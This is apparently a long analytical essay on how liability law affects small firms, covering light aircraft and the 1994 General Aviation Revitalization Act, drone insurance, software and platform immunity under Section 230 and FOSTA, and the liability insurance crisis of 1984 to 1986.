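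Light aircraft have a long liability tail, meaning that claims can arrive decades after a sale. Many planes fly for 30 years or more, and before 1994 federal law set no limit on how old a plane could be when its maker was sued. One lawsuit against Cessna concerned a 47-year-old plane. Claims were also expensive to defend. Beech reviewed 203 crashes over four years and said that federal investigators had not blamed its design or manufacturing for any of them, yet it spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim, or more than $100m in all.

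Insurance became so hard to get that the big makers carried most of the risk themselves. Cessna paid the first $50m of claims each year and Beech the first $100m. A start-up could not have covered claims that large, so it would have had to find one of the few policies available or go uninsured.

However, the cost per plane is a misleading measure of how much lawsuits reduced sales. Most claims in any year concern planes sold earlier, so a company has to pay them whether or not it builds any more. Cessna spent almost $25m a year on lawsuits during the eight years in which it built no piston planes. The makers' cost per plane was high partly because sales had collapsed, leaving fewer new planes to divide these costs among. The industry shipped only about 2,500 aircraft in 1985, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), a trade press article. Spread over those, $210m comes to $84,000 each,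 compared with about $12,000 each over 18,000 planes.

Prices also suggest that new buyers did not pay the full cost of liability. The average price of a new single-engine piston plane rose from just over $25,000 in 1975 to nearly $112,000 in 1990, slightly more than doubling after inflation. The increase was about $57,000 in 1990 dollars, less than the lowest figure the companies gave for liability alone.

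Several other things were reducing sales at the same time:

- Manufacturers had shipped thousands of planes a year in the 1970s, so buyers could choose from a large stock of cheaper used ones, and the experts GAO consulted saw no important advances in the new ones.
- Fuel and maintenance became more expensive.
- The United States had three recessions between 1980 and 1991.
- Congress repealed a tax credit that had made planes cheaper for businesses, and for a time it also charged a luxury tax.
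- The number of student pilots fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to 96,000 in 1994, and GAO's experts thought people were choosing hobbies that needed less training, such as boating and skiing.

Trial lawyers added that Beech and Cessna were together earning about $100m a year while asking Congress for help. They argued that the companies had simply moved to business jets because jets were more profitable.

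Demand for small planes persisted, though. Personal flying and flight training grew in the mid- and late 1980s, even as business flying declined. From 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more new single-engine planes built from kits than built in traditional factories. This suggests that many people wanted a plane but not at the factory price, which liability helped push up.

Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, accept that lawsuits may have hurt the light aircraft industry but say the size of the effect is not well understood. They warn against treating the industry as a test case for wider changes to liability law. Their caution seems right, because liability costs rose in the same years as the recessions and the glut of used planes, and industry totals can't separate their effects.

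### An older fleet and home-built planes

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, conclude that rising liability expenses reduced sales of new planes by 90%. Those expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, the same increase as in the trade association's figures. With so few new planes sold, the average plane grew older, and Nelson and Drews estimate that this raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

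The recorded accident rate fell from about 10 per 100,000 flight hours in 1982 to about 7 in 1998. The estimate implies that with a younger fleet it would have fallen further, to between 5 and 6. Liability's share of that difference depends on how much of the collapse in sales it caused. If liability caused only half of the ageing, it would account for only about half of the extra accidents.

Nelson and Drews also found that higher prices for factory-built planes increased sales of home-built ones, which have higher accident and fatality rates. Product liability, which is meant to make products safer, may have moved some buyers to more dangerous planes.

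Kits also gave small firms another way into the market. The customer does much of the building, so an injured person may find it harder to blame the company that sold the kit. The company also avoids the cost of certifying a finished plane. Counting only factory-built planes would miss these firms and overstate the loss of small innovators. But kit makers avoided part of the approval process as well as part of the liability, so their growth doesn't isolate the effect of either.

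### What the 1994 Act changed

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 is a statute of repose for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not on scheduled passenger flights. After an accident, nobody can sue the manufacturer if it delivered the plane to the first buyer or dealer more than 18 years earlier. Each replacement part starts its own 18-year period when a mechanic installs it, so the maker of a newer part in an old plane can still be liable.

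The Act has four exceptions. It does not protect a maker that hid safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or one that gave a longer written warranty. People on the ground and passengers on medical flights can still sue. A helicopter that Bell built in 1976 crashed in 1998 and killed four people. A California court let a lawsuit over the crash go ahead because Bell had not told the FAA about at least five military crashes involving the same part.

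Congress reasoned that federal oversight and regular inspections would reveal nearly all design faults within 18 years. Beech's V-tail Bonanza was a notable counterexample. Its tail structure had a history of failures, usually in fatal crashes, and Beech took more than 25 years to acknowledge the defect. Rodriguez thinks the exception for hidden information would have allowed lawsuits in such a case.

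The Act helped established manufacturers much more than start-ups. About 65% of light aircraft were already past the age limit when the Act passed, according to Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 draft study, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*. Established manufacturers were immediately freed from much of their liability. A start-up had no old planes, so it gained only on accidents that might happen 18 or more years after its first sale.

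Suppose a new plane creates the same expected liability cost in each of 28 years, the average life that GAO gives. The Act removes the last ten years of that cost, or 36%. At a 7% discount rate, however, those years make up only about 17% of the cost's present value. A new company first has to survive the 18 years in which the Act does not reduce its liability.

The Act may even have left some small firms worse off. Lawyers turned to suing businesses that it often does not protect, such as repair shops, plane rental companies and flight schools. Rodriguez reports that insurance rates for some of them tripled.

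### What happened to production

Shipments by American manufacturers tripled between 1994 and 2000. Later totals cover makers around the world, so they overstate the American recovery.

| Year | Airplanes shipped | Makers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 18,000 | American |
| 1994 | 928 | American |
| 2000 | 2,816 | American |
| 2013 | 2,256 | Worldwide |
| 2025 | 3,230 | Worldwide |

Cessna had promised to build piston planes again if the law passed. It announced a new factory within four months of the law's passage, opened it in Kansas in 1996 and had shipped 3,000 planes by 2001. Cessna's return and higher output at makers such as Beech produced much of the recovery in piston planes. One large maker told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. Cessna's return is good evidence that liability had helped keep it out of the market, although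 it also had a political reason to keep such a public promise.

GAO asked six experts to rank the causes of the recovery, and they ranked the Act first, ahead of the growing economy and schemes that let businesses share a plane. Three of the six were officials of aviation associations, including the manufacturers' association. The Act did not make planes cheaper, though its supporters had hoped it would. After inflation, the average new piston plane cost 25% more in 1999 than in 1994, an increase the industry attributed partly to better technology.

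The Act does seem to have led to the development of at least one invention that a company had held back. Unison Industries made magnetos, an old ignition technology that many piston engines still used. Before 1985 it was developing an electronic system that would have improved engines and reduced maintenance, but it held the system back because it feared that a better product would cast doubt on its existing ones in court. Medical device makers told Galasso and Luo that they had the same worry about redesigns. After 1994 Unison spent $3m developing the new ignition, and one of its executives told Congress that the company would not have done so without the Act.

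The new ignition still carried 18 years of liability, so Unison gained mainly from protection for its old magnetos. A start-up with no old products would not have faced liability for them, so in that respect the law before 1994 gave newcomers an advantage over established firms.

The most successful newcomer is Cirrus. Neither Cirrus nor Lancair, another young firm, was a production aircraft maker in the early 1990s (Aviation Consumer, *The World According to GARA*). Cirrus's SR20 entered the market in 1999 (Australian Flying, *Piper and Cessna Fight Out Market Leadership*). In 2025 Cirrus delivered 797 aircraft, more than any other general aviation maker (FLYING, *Cirrus Again Tops GA Aircraft Deliveries in 2025*). Piston planes made up 691 of those, about 39% of the 1,782 piston deliveries that GAMA, the manufacturers' association, counted worldwide.

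Cirrus entered this market as a small company and grew to lead it. Its success is weak evidence that the 1994 Act made this possible, because Cirrus could still be sued until about 2017 over any SR20 it sold in 1999. The Act could have helped indirectly by making insurers and investors more willing to back the industry. Cirrus may also have succeeded because the older companies had long offered buyers little that was new.

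Demand alone can also produce large swings in sales. Manufacturers worldwide shipped 600 piston planes in the first quarter of 2006, the peak year, and 221 in the first quarter of 2014, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2014). The 18-year limit applied throughout that period. The strong economy of the late 1990s probably contributed to that decade's recovery too.

### When owners could no longer sue

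The clearest evidence from the Act is about safety. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied what happened to planes whose makers were no longer liable. Moral hazard means taking less care because somebody else will bear part of the loss. Once a plane is 18 years old, its owner and pilot can no longer sue the manufacturer, which by then can do little about the design. If accidents become less common after that, it is probably because the people flying the planes have changed their behaviour.

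A plane's chance of an accident fell by 13.6%, according to the published estimate reported in Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The 2008 draft put the fall at about 11%, or roughly 150 fewer accidents a year.

In the draft, Helland and Tabarrok used US registration and accident records from 1982 to 2003 and controlled for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. They compared older and younger planes before and after the Act took effect in 1994, and separately followed planes that turned 18 in later years. The two methods showed falls of 11.2% and 11.6%. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the fall disappeared. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

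Owners and pilots flew less and took more precautions. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low starting point. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Part of the gain in safety therefore came from flying less, which is a loss to people who enjoy flying or need to travel.

The result fits a product whose user controls most of the danger. Pilot error causes more than two-thirds of general aviation accidents, while a congressional committee attributed only 1% to design or manufacturing defects. The study looks at planes that companies had already built, so it provides little evidence about how carefully they design new planes when they know their liability will end.

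### Drones

Few studies isolate the effect of liability on drone companies. The European Commission's *Study on the Third-Party Liability and Insurance Requirements of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2014) offers survey evidence. Its consultants contacted 110 regulators, insurers, drone companies and other organisations, and more than 60% agreed to answer. The study mainly concerns the liability of operators, the firms that fly drones, for injuring bystanders or damaging property, rather than the product liability of manufacturers.

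European Union rules already required operators to carry this third-party insurance, and in most member states they were strictly liable for damage. Most operators who answered said that all their insurance together cost 5% to 15% of their operating costs. Insurers said that third-party cover made up about a fifth of a typical package, because operators damage their own drones far more often than they hurt anyone else. The consultants therefore estimated that third-party cover cost 1% to 3% of operating costs, or €500 to €1,500 a year for an operator with annual costs of €50,000.

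These figures are rough because answers ranged from 0.001% to 80% of costs, and operators were generally unwilling to disclose their premiums. The survey also could not show how many people had given up because they could not get insurance, or how many were flying illegally without it. The consultants thought uninsured flying was a real risk because anyone could buy a small drone and start work immediately. These operators may have few assets, so the judgment-proof problem applies to them too.

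Availability was a bigger difficulty than price. The table groups the countries that the study lists.

| Rules in 2014 | Insurers offered cover | No cover available |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial flights allowed | Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Poland, Romania |
| No rules yet, or commercial flights banned | Belgium, Spain | Hungary |

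Insurers were cautious about drones because they had little accident data, and one large claim could cancel out everything they had earned from drone coverage. They judged applicants on claims history, flight hours, pilots' qualifications and the manufacturer's expertise. A new operator flying a new company's drone would score badly on most of these, even if the operator and the manufacturer were both careful.

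In Australia, cover became cheaper as insurers gained experience. One insurer offered it in 2005, and at least four did by 2014. The annual premium for A$10m of third-party cover fell from about A$10,000 to between A$2,000 and A$5,000. Australian law did not require operators to insure, but their trade association said it was "almost impossible" to get work without cover. These premiums date from the industry's early years, so they are a poor guide to what a small operator pays in 2026.

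The consultants found no evidence that differences in liability law between member states had held back the drone market. This is a weak test, because operators in every member state faced the same minimum insurance requirement and nobody had good data on the size of the market.

A later study for the European Parliament, which the Sant'Anna School in Italy summarises, proposes holding liable whoever can best identify, control and manage a risk. For a flight over a crowd, that would usually be the drone's operator, much as the pilot controls most of the danger in a light aircraft. If a faulty software update made many drones crash, it would more likely be the maker.

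Approval rules make it hard to learn about liability by comparing countries. Insurers relied on pilot licences and airworthiness certificates to judge whether an operator was safe. In a country that was slow to write rules, there were fewer legal customers and insurers had less information about them. If few drone firms started there, the cause could have been the rules, the lack of insurance or both.

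Foreign competition also makes the effect of liability harder to measure, especially for drone makers. During the 2010s the Chinese company DJI came to dominate sales of small drones in countries with very different liability laws. A European or American start-up that closed in those years may have lost its customers to a cheaper or better drone. Researchers would need to know why each company failed before attributing any of these closures to liability.

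## Did freedom from liability help small software firms and online platforms?

Aircraft makers needed a certificate before they could sell a plane, and they faced lawsuits over it for decades afterwards. American software makers have mostly needed no regulator's approval and have rarely paid for defects. Two laws from the 1990s have also protected online platforms, which publish what their users post, from some liability. Small software firms and platforms multiplied, and technology industry groups credit the law. Those groups also paid for or published much of the evidence.

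### Why software makers rarely pay for defects

The first obstacle for a customer who loses money because of faulty software is the licence. Software makers sell their programs "as is" and disclaim liability in long standard contracts. Lawfare's *Bad Code* explains that American courts uphold these terms because the commercial code that states have adopted lets buyers and sellers agree their own. Makers of physical goods once used similar disclaimers. According to the Hyperdimensional newsletter article *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, courts stopped enforcing those when they adopted strict liability but kept enforcing the ones for software.

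Suing outside the contract is no easier. Under the economic loss rule, people usually can't recover damages for a stranger's carelessness if it only cost them money, without injuring them or damaging their property. Most software failures cause only financial loss, through lost business, stolen data or ransom payments. In *The Economic Loss Rule*, Farnsworth calls the rule the most important development of the past generation in American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and also the most confusing, since states draw its limits in different places.

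Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, explains why courts hesitate to go further. Every customer runs the same code, so one bad update can hit all of them within hours, as an update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. The losses also spread to people who never bought the software, such as passengers on grounded flights. A few companies dominate many software markets, so bankrupting one could leave its customers less secure.

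Small firms also have the first two problems. Suppose a firm with $2m of annual sales has 500 business customers, and a faulty update costs each of them $20,000. The customers' losses total $10m, or five years of the firm's sales. A small machine maker's failures would more often appear one at a time, so it could change the design after the first.

A customer who gets past the licence still faces other obstacles. The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law* points out that users of free software have paid nothing, so they usually have no contract to sue on. Courts also disagree on whether software is a product. *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* (Lubin, 2024) surveyed the law of all 50 states and found widespread inconsistency. The number of flaws a careful programmer may leave in is also unsettled. Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* concludes that the question "How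 buggy is too buggy?" would arise under warranty, negligence and product liability law alike.

This freedom from liability covers financial loss far more than injury. If faulty code in a pacemaker or a car's brakes hurts someone, the economic loss rule does not apply, and courts are much less willing to enforce a disclaimer. Most small software firms sell nothing that could physically hurt anyone, so they have faced little product liability.

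### What the exemption gave and what it cost

Researchers have no comparison group to show whether freedom from liability caused small software firms to flourish, because courts across the country enforced software makers' liability disclaimers. Software also suits small firms for reasons unrelated to liability. It needs no factory, an extra copy costs almost nothing, and a few programmers can launch a product in months.

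There also seems to be no published study of software firms that became more exposed to lawsuits. The United States has never increased that exposure across the industry. The European Union's new directive, which covers software, will give researchers their first large increase to study.

An American proposal shows how hard it would be to make software firms liable without ruining them. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body that Congress created, suggested letting victims recover economic losses of more than $75,000 from software vendors, with a cap of 15% of the vendor's annual revenue. Musser points out that the cap might mean little. If it applied to each victim separately, 425 large corporate customers could together claim 6,375% of a year's revenue. If it applied to all of them together, the first victims to win in court would take the money. The cap would not limit legal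 fees either. For a firm with $2m of sales, it would limit damages to $300,000, but a full defence could cost another $300,000.

The exemption probably weakens security. When attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers and in Log4j, a free component inside many other programs, the users bore the losses. A speaker in the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem* compared this with the early car industry, when buyers bore the losses from flaws in their new cars. The Biden administration argued in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy that disclaimers had reduced software makers' incentive to design securely and test before release, according to Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift*.

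Freedom from liability plausibly makes software less secure, because a firm that does not pay for a breach has less reason to prevent one, and customers can rarely tell secure code from insecure code. But nobody seems to have measured how much safer software would be if its makers were liable. If software firms responded as the device makers in Rogers's study did, the smallest would improve least.

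The Trump administration has moved away from the idea. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) reports that the administration had already reversed an effort to set stricter security requirements for companies that sell software to the federal government. In its March 2026 strategy, it promises to "address liability", as CPO Magazine notes, but in a passage about reducing the regulatory burden.

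### How the law protects platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main American form of platform immunity. Loosely, it makes users rather than websites responsible for what users post, and it lets a website remove some posts without becoming liable for the rest. In *The Unintended Consequences of Internet Regulation*, Masnick (2023) stresses that a platform can often get out of a lawsuit near the start, before the expensive exchange of evidence. Masnick runs the Copia Institute, a think tank, which published the report with the research centre of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies.

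Section 230 does not cover copyright, so platforms rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which offers a conditional protection called a safe harbour. To qualify, a platform must quickly remove material that a copyright owner reports, but it does not have to search its site for pirated material. The user who posted the material can object that the post was lawful.

A platform outside the safe harbour risks damages unrelated to any harm it did. Copyright owners can choose fixed damages of $750 to $150,000 for each violation instead of proving their losses. A site with 1,000 pirated songs could owe between $750,000 and $150m.

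### What a lawsuit costs a start-up

Engine's *Primer* estimates what platforms pay to defend lawsuits over users' posts. Engine, a non-profit group that lobbies for start-ups, took the figures from interviews with lawyers and first published them in 2019.

| How far the dispute goes | Legal cost |
|---|---|
| Threatening letter, no lawsuit | Up to about $3,000 |
| Motion to dismiss at the start | $15,000–$80,000, typically $40,000 or less |
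| Early ruling on a few agreed facts | $15,000–$150,000 or more |
| Exchange of evidence and towards trial | $100,000–$500,000 or more |

With Section 230, a platform can often end a case at the second row. Without it, a case with disputed facts can reach the last row, though most start-ups would settle first. A start-up with $1m in the bank would spend 4% of it on a $40,000 motion and 30% on a $300,000 defence, and American defendants rarely recover their legal costs even when they win.

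These are rough numbers from an interested party, and most of the lawyers could only guess at the cost of the later stages. Other estimates are roughly similar. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group whose study Masnick quotes, estimates that even an early dismissal can cost $100,000. DuPont's average cost per jaw implant lawsuit also falls inside Engine's overall range.

The form of the protection matters as well as its strength. Veoh, a video site that started at about the same time as YouTube with roughly ten times as much funding, qualified for the copyright safe harbour, but Universal Music still sued it in 2007. Veoh won in the trial court in 2009 and on appeal in 2013, but it went bankrupt between the two rulings, largely because of its legal fees. When a safe harbour has conditions, a plaintiff can dispute whether the platform met them, and settling that dispute takes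 evidence and time. The media company Viacom brought a similar lawsuit against YouTube, but by then Google owned YouTube and could pay for the defence.

Veoh is an extreme case, and Masnick chose it to make a point. Veoh may also have been losing to YouTube already, which would have made investors reluctant to pay for its lawyers.

### Copyright rulings and investors

Investors' reactions to a legal change are easier to measure than the number of start-ups that fail. The American cable company Cablevision wanted to let its customers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. In August 2008 a federal appeals court held that the customers made the copies, so Cablevision was not directly infringing copyright. The ruling reduced the legal risk for other companies that store customers' files remotely, such as cloud computing firms.

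*The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011), by the Harvard Business School economist Josh Lerner, compared venture capital investment in cloud computing in the United States and the European Union before and after the ruling. It estimated that the ruling brought American firms an extra $728m to $1.3bn in investment over two and a half years. CCIA paid for the study. *Lost in the Clouds* (2015), by Lerner and Greg Rafert, added France and Germany, where investment in cloud firms fell after courts ruled against similar recording services.

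An American head start in cloud computing could explain the rise in venture capital after the Cablevision ruling, but it would less easily explain the falls in France and Germany after rulings that went the other way. Still, the 2008 ruling came just before the worst of the financial crisis, and Europe's later debt troubles may have widened the gap between American and European investment. Venture capital totals are also a poor measure of how many new firms started, since a few large deals can make up most of the total.

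Broader comparisons of America and Europe are less persuasive. The Copia Institute's *Don't Shoot The Message Board* (2020) suggests that Section 230 led to two or three times as much investment in American internet platforms as Europe's more limited protection did. It adds that American platforms were five times as likely to raise over $10m. NetChoice, a trade association, hosted the report's release and announced it in *Section 230 Enables American Innovation to Flourish, Igniting Investment Opportunities for Startups*. American start-ups raise more venture capital than European ones in many industries where Section 230 is irrelevant, so these ratios cannot measure the law's effect.

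Other researchers asked investors what they would do. For *The Impact of U.S. Internet Copyright Regulations on Early-Stage Investment*, Le Merle, Sarma and colleagues surveyed 189 American angel investors (wealthy people who put their own money into young companies) and interviewed 24 venture capitalists. Google, which owned YouTube, paid the consultancy Booz & Company for the study in 2011. The table gives the share of angels who said they would be interested in investing in a particular company that distributes digital content.

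| Copyright law | Angels interested |
|---|---|
| As it stood | 27% |
| Penalties limited for sites that act in good faith | 58% |
| Sites able to resolve disputes quickly | 57% |
| Users easier to prosecute | 14% |
| Sites liable for what users upload | 5% |

The widely quoted 81% fall in interested investors is the drop from 27% to 5%, or from about 51 people to about 10. About nine in ten investors also said uncertain and potentially large damages made them uncomfortable. Fifth Era's *The Impact of Internet Regulation on Early Stage Investment* (2014) reports a similar figure, 85%, across eight countries.

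Surveys like these are better evidence of what investors dislike than of what they will do. Angel investors in the Booz survey said that if sites became liable, they would need an extra return of 20 times their money, on top of an average that the report puts at about three times. Few investments return 23 times the money, so taken literally, the answer means funding would nearly stop. An investor who gives that answer may simply be objecting to liability, since a survey answer doesn't commit them to anything. Many of the investors also presumably owned shares in the kind of company the question described, which gave them a stake in the debate.

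The answers about procedure may be more useful. Interest more than doubled when the survey offered quick dispute resolution or limited penalties without changing who was responsible. This agrees with Engine's figures, in which most of the cost of a weak claim comes from its length.

### When Congress narrowed the immunity

FOSTA, enacted in April 2018, was the first exception Congress had added to Section 230 since its passage. It lets victims and state prosecutors pursue platforms under certain sex trafficking laws. Masnick counted funding rounds for social media companies in the two years before and after FOSTA.

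| Companies and stage | Rounds before | Rounds after | Change in rounds | Change in money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early | 327 | 294 | −10% | −15% |
| European Union, early | 111 | 81 | −27% | −35% |
| United States, later | 202 | 142 | −30% | −50% |
| European Union, later | 57 | 51 | −11% | −8% |
| China, later | 67 | 43 | −36% | −4% |

Masnick concludes that FOSTA may have made investors more hesitant, because later-stage funding halved in the United States, from $5.8bn to $2.9bn, and barely changed elsewhere. But the number of later-stage rounds fell more in China, where FOSTA did not apply, than in the United States. The gap between the American and European falls in later-stage rounds could also be due to chance. In a simple test that treats rounds as independent events, chance would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

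A few big deals can swing the money totals, and Masnick's later-stage group includes share sales by companies already on the stock market. The early-stage rows matter most for small innovators, and they show the United States doing better than Europe after FOSTA changed the law. If FOSTA had scared investors away from new social media companies, early funding should have fallen more in the United States than in Europe.

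Germany's NetzDG law seems to offer a clearer case. It requires platforms with more than 2 million users to remove some illegal posts within 24 hours. Masnick found that 21% of funding rounds for German social media companies were at the venture stage or later in the three years before the law. In the three years after it, none of the 33 rounds was a venture round, while later-stage funding continued in France and Britain. But Germany had only slightly more rounds before the law, so the drop amounts to seven or eight deals. Young companies below the threshold also had no duties under the law, although their investors may have worried about reaching it.

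The burden is easier to see at SoundCloud, a music-sharing company based in Germany. By 2021, six of its 280 staff there, about 2%, worked on these complaints, along with seven outside agents. It had received no complaints in April and May 2018 but 50 that July, so it needed enough people for the busiest month. YouTube, which is vastly larger, used 77 people. Compliance costs that grow much more slowly than the company are a heavier burden for small platforms, as is the cost of a legal defence.

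### Did immunity mainly help the giants?

The Cato Institute (2026), which defends Section 230, argues that wider liability would entrench big technology companies, while some critics see the law as a handout to them. It also argues that countless websites have prospered because of the law, but it has no group of unprotected American websites to compare them with.

The two views are partly compatible. If lawsuits rise with the number of users, immunity saves the largest platforms the most money. It probably saves small platforms more as a share of revenue, because a lawsuit costs them about as much to defend as it costs a large platform. Repealing Section 230 could therefore cost the largest platforms billions and still leave them with fewer rivals. Tummarello (2024), in *Testimony of Kate Tummarello*, defended the law on behalf of Engine at a congressional hearing on a bill to end it and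 stressed that it works for platforms of every size.

Immunity can also weaken safety. A platform that is not liable for harmful posts will moderate them only as much as its users and advertisers demand or its owners think is right. Immunity removes a strong incentive from large platforms but a weaker one from small platforms, because bankruptcy already limits what a small platform can lose in damages. Investment totals do not measure this loss of safety, since they rise whether the extra money goes into useful services or into services that grow by ignoring harm.

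FOSTA was meant to restore some of that incentive, but the results were poor. According to Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform*, GAO reported in 2021 that federal prosecutors had made little use of the law's new criminal penalties. GAO also found that platforms had moved overseas, where American police had more trouble getting evidence. Part of that shift probably came from the prosecution of Backpage, a large site for sex advertisements. Prosecutors had charged its operators under older laws days before FOSTA took effect. Goldman's *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* reviews a study in which trafficking cases fell by 2.5% and prostitution arrests rose by 5.7%. The fall in cases could mean less trafficking or less success in finding it.

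Companies with no part in trafficking became more cautious. Craigslist closed all its personal advertisements. Victims sued Salesforce and Mailchimp because sites or people involved in trafficking had used their ordinary business software. All three were established companies, and nobody appears to have counted the small sites that closed or never opened.

### Lawsuits over injury

Almost all of this evidence concerns speech or copyright. A platform that loses a copyright case can owe far more than the harm it caused, whereas product liability damages are usually based on the victim's injuries. A manufacturer is also liable for its own design and doesn't have to police what millions of strangers write, as a platform does. Investors who fear platform liability might accept product liability, but neither the Booz survey nor the Cablevision study tests this.

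Newer lawsuits against platforms come closer to product liability because they target the design of a service rather than the posts on it. *Design-Based Lawsuits Against Platform Companies Reveal Fault Lines* (McBrien, 2024) describes claims by dozens of state attorneys general that Meta built features to addict and manipulate users. Meta argued that Section 230 protected it. Judges have disagreed about how far the immunity reaches in such cases, and a company of Meta's size can afford to litigate the question.

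Omegle was a small site that paired strangers at random for video chats. A young woman sued it because, when she was 11, it had paired her with a man who went on to abuse her. In 2022 a federal court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, a ruling Goldman covered on his law blog. The judge reasoned that Omegle could have avoided the harm by not pairing adults with children, which would not have required monitoring what anyone said.

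Omegle closed in November 2023 as part of a settlement. Its founder, Leif K-Brooks, wrote that running it was no longer sustainable, financially or psychologically. Omegle would appear in a count of start-ups as a small innovator lost to liability, but the lawsuit also shut down a service that had been introducing children to abusers.

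## Can small firms buy liability insurance, and what happens when they cannot?

Most American software firms and online platforms have had little liability to insure against. Makers of other products either carry the risk themselves or pay an insurer to carry it. Insurers base their prices largely on past claims, and a new firm with a new product has none.

### How insurers set a price

Product liability cover usually comes as part of a firm's general liability policy. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1988), a survey of businesses and insurance brokers, describes how insurers priced these policies. They grouped buyers with similar risks into classes, and the Insurance Services Office used claims data from many insurers to suggest a rate for each class. Each insurer then adjusted that rate for the buyer's own record. The premium usually rose with the product's sales (Beatty, Gron and Jorgensen,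 *Corporate risk management*, 2005).

The firm pays the first part of a claim (the deductible), and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. A firm that wants more protection buys excess cover, often from other insurers. The typical policy covers injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues later. Under a claims-made policy, which covers only claims that arrive during the year, a firm that cannot renew loses its protection for products it has already sold.

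An insurance class works only if its members have similar risks. Suppose a class contains equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-risk firms, with expected claims of $2,000, $6,000 and $16,000 a year. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges every firm the average plus a 25% loading, or $10,000. Each firm is willing to pay up to twice its own expected claims.

| Year | Firms in the pool | Average expected claims | Premium | Who leaves |
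|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three groups | $8,000 | $10,000 | Low-risk firms |
| 2 | Medium and high risk | $11,000 | $13,750 | Medium-risk firms |
| 3 | High risk | $16,000 | $20,000 | Nobody |

Economists call this adverse selection. If the insurer could tell the firms apart, it would charge them $2,500, $7,500 and $20,000, and they would all buy.

Serious claims are rare, so an insurer needs many years of claims history to tell a risky firm from a safe one. A firm with a 1% yearly chance of a large claim has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and a firm three times as risky still has a 74% chance. A start-up has no long claims history, so insurers have even less evidence of its risk.

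Actual premiums fit what actuaries and underwriters said about charging more for uncertain risks. Geistfeld cites a study by Viscusi of many policies issued from 1980 to 1984, in which premiums tended to be higher where the risk was harder to estimate. He also cites a federal study from the 1970s that found insurers rarely based premiums on how dangerous the product was, so a careful new firm would have had little to gain from showing an insurer its safety tests. Insurers later tied prices more closely to risk.

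### The crisis of 1984 to 1986

In the mid-1980s, American firms with good records also had trouble getting cover. Liability premiums rose 78% in 1985 and 68% in 1986, tripling the total over the two years, according to Cummins and Weiss's *The Structure, Conduct, and Regulation of the Property-Liability Insurance Industry*. Some buyers' premiums rose several hundred percent, and many could not get cover at any price.

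Priest's *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* describes the particular trouble that nurse-midwives, day care centres and city governments had finding an insurer. Elsewhere, insurers raised deductibles, lowered limits, added exclusions and switched to claims-made policies. Few insurers left the market altogether. Cummins and Weiss count 573 companies writing general liability policies in 1981, 617 in 1985 and 737 in 1989.

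Small businesses seem to have suffered less than large ones. In GAO's survey, large organisations' median premiums rose by between 43% and 214%, depending on the type of cover. Small businesses' median premium for general liability rose by 14%, and few of them reported difficulty in getting cover. But insurance still took a larger share of small businesses' receipts: 1.2% in 1986, compared with 0.6% for large organisations.

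Only 57 small businesses answered the survey, and GAO had sampled an association made up mostly of small, owner-run firms of all kinds. GAO warned that such a broad sample would miss groups of organisations with worse problems. A start-up with an untried medical device could easily have been in one of those groups, so the survey is reassuring about ordinary small businesses but not about small innovators.

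Priest cites a Conference Board survey in which a quarter of the largest American corporations said they had withdrawn products or services because of liability. Geistfeld notes that Conference Board surveys had poor response rates and possible biases. Neither GAO nor the Conference Board measured how many small manufacturers dropped a product because they could not insure it.

### Was it the law or the insurers' finances?

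Priest blamed the courts. As they expanded liability, manufacturers in effect began to insure their customers against accidents, with the premium included in the product's price. A car insurer can charge a teenager more than a careful commuter, but a carmaker has to cover injuries to both at the same price. The risks inside each pool therefore vary more, and the safest members leave, as in the table above.

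In Priest's account, insurers raised deductibles and added exclusions to keep their safer customers, and refused to sell only when they could not maintain a viable pool of customers. This would also explain why the amount of insurance sold fell even though greater liability should make firms want more of it.

The rival explanation is that insurers run short of capital, the money they hold to pay unexpectedly large claims. After heavy losses, an insurer cannot quickly raise more capital, so it sells less cover and charges more for it. The higher prices rebuild insurers' capital, and competition then pushes prices down until losses mount again. Winter's *The Liability Insurance Market* (1991) describes repeated cycles of this kind and notes that they had increasingly affected liability insurance since the 1960s. Cummins and Weiss put the average cycle at about six years.

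The timing of the premium increases favours the capital explanation. Beatty and colleagues review studies showing that expected claims had been rising since the late 1970s, while premiums stayed fairly stable or fell until 1985. Premiums then rose faster than expected claims could explain, and some insurers' profits grew rapidly. If the law alone had driven premiums, they should have risen earlier and more gradually.

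*Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* points out that the capital model doesn't explain why some buyers couldn't get cover at any price. Priest's theory explains this better. *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis* concludes that no single explanation is enough, though it considers the legal climate the main long-term cause. The two accounts are compatible, since years of underpriced liability could have used up insurers' capital, causing the shortage that made prices jump.

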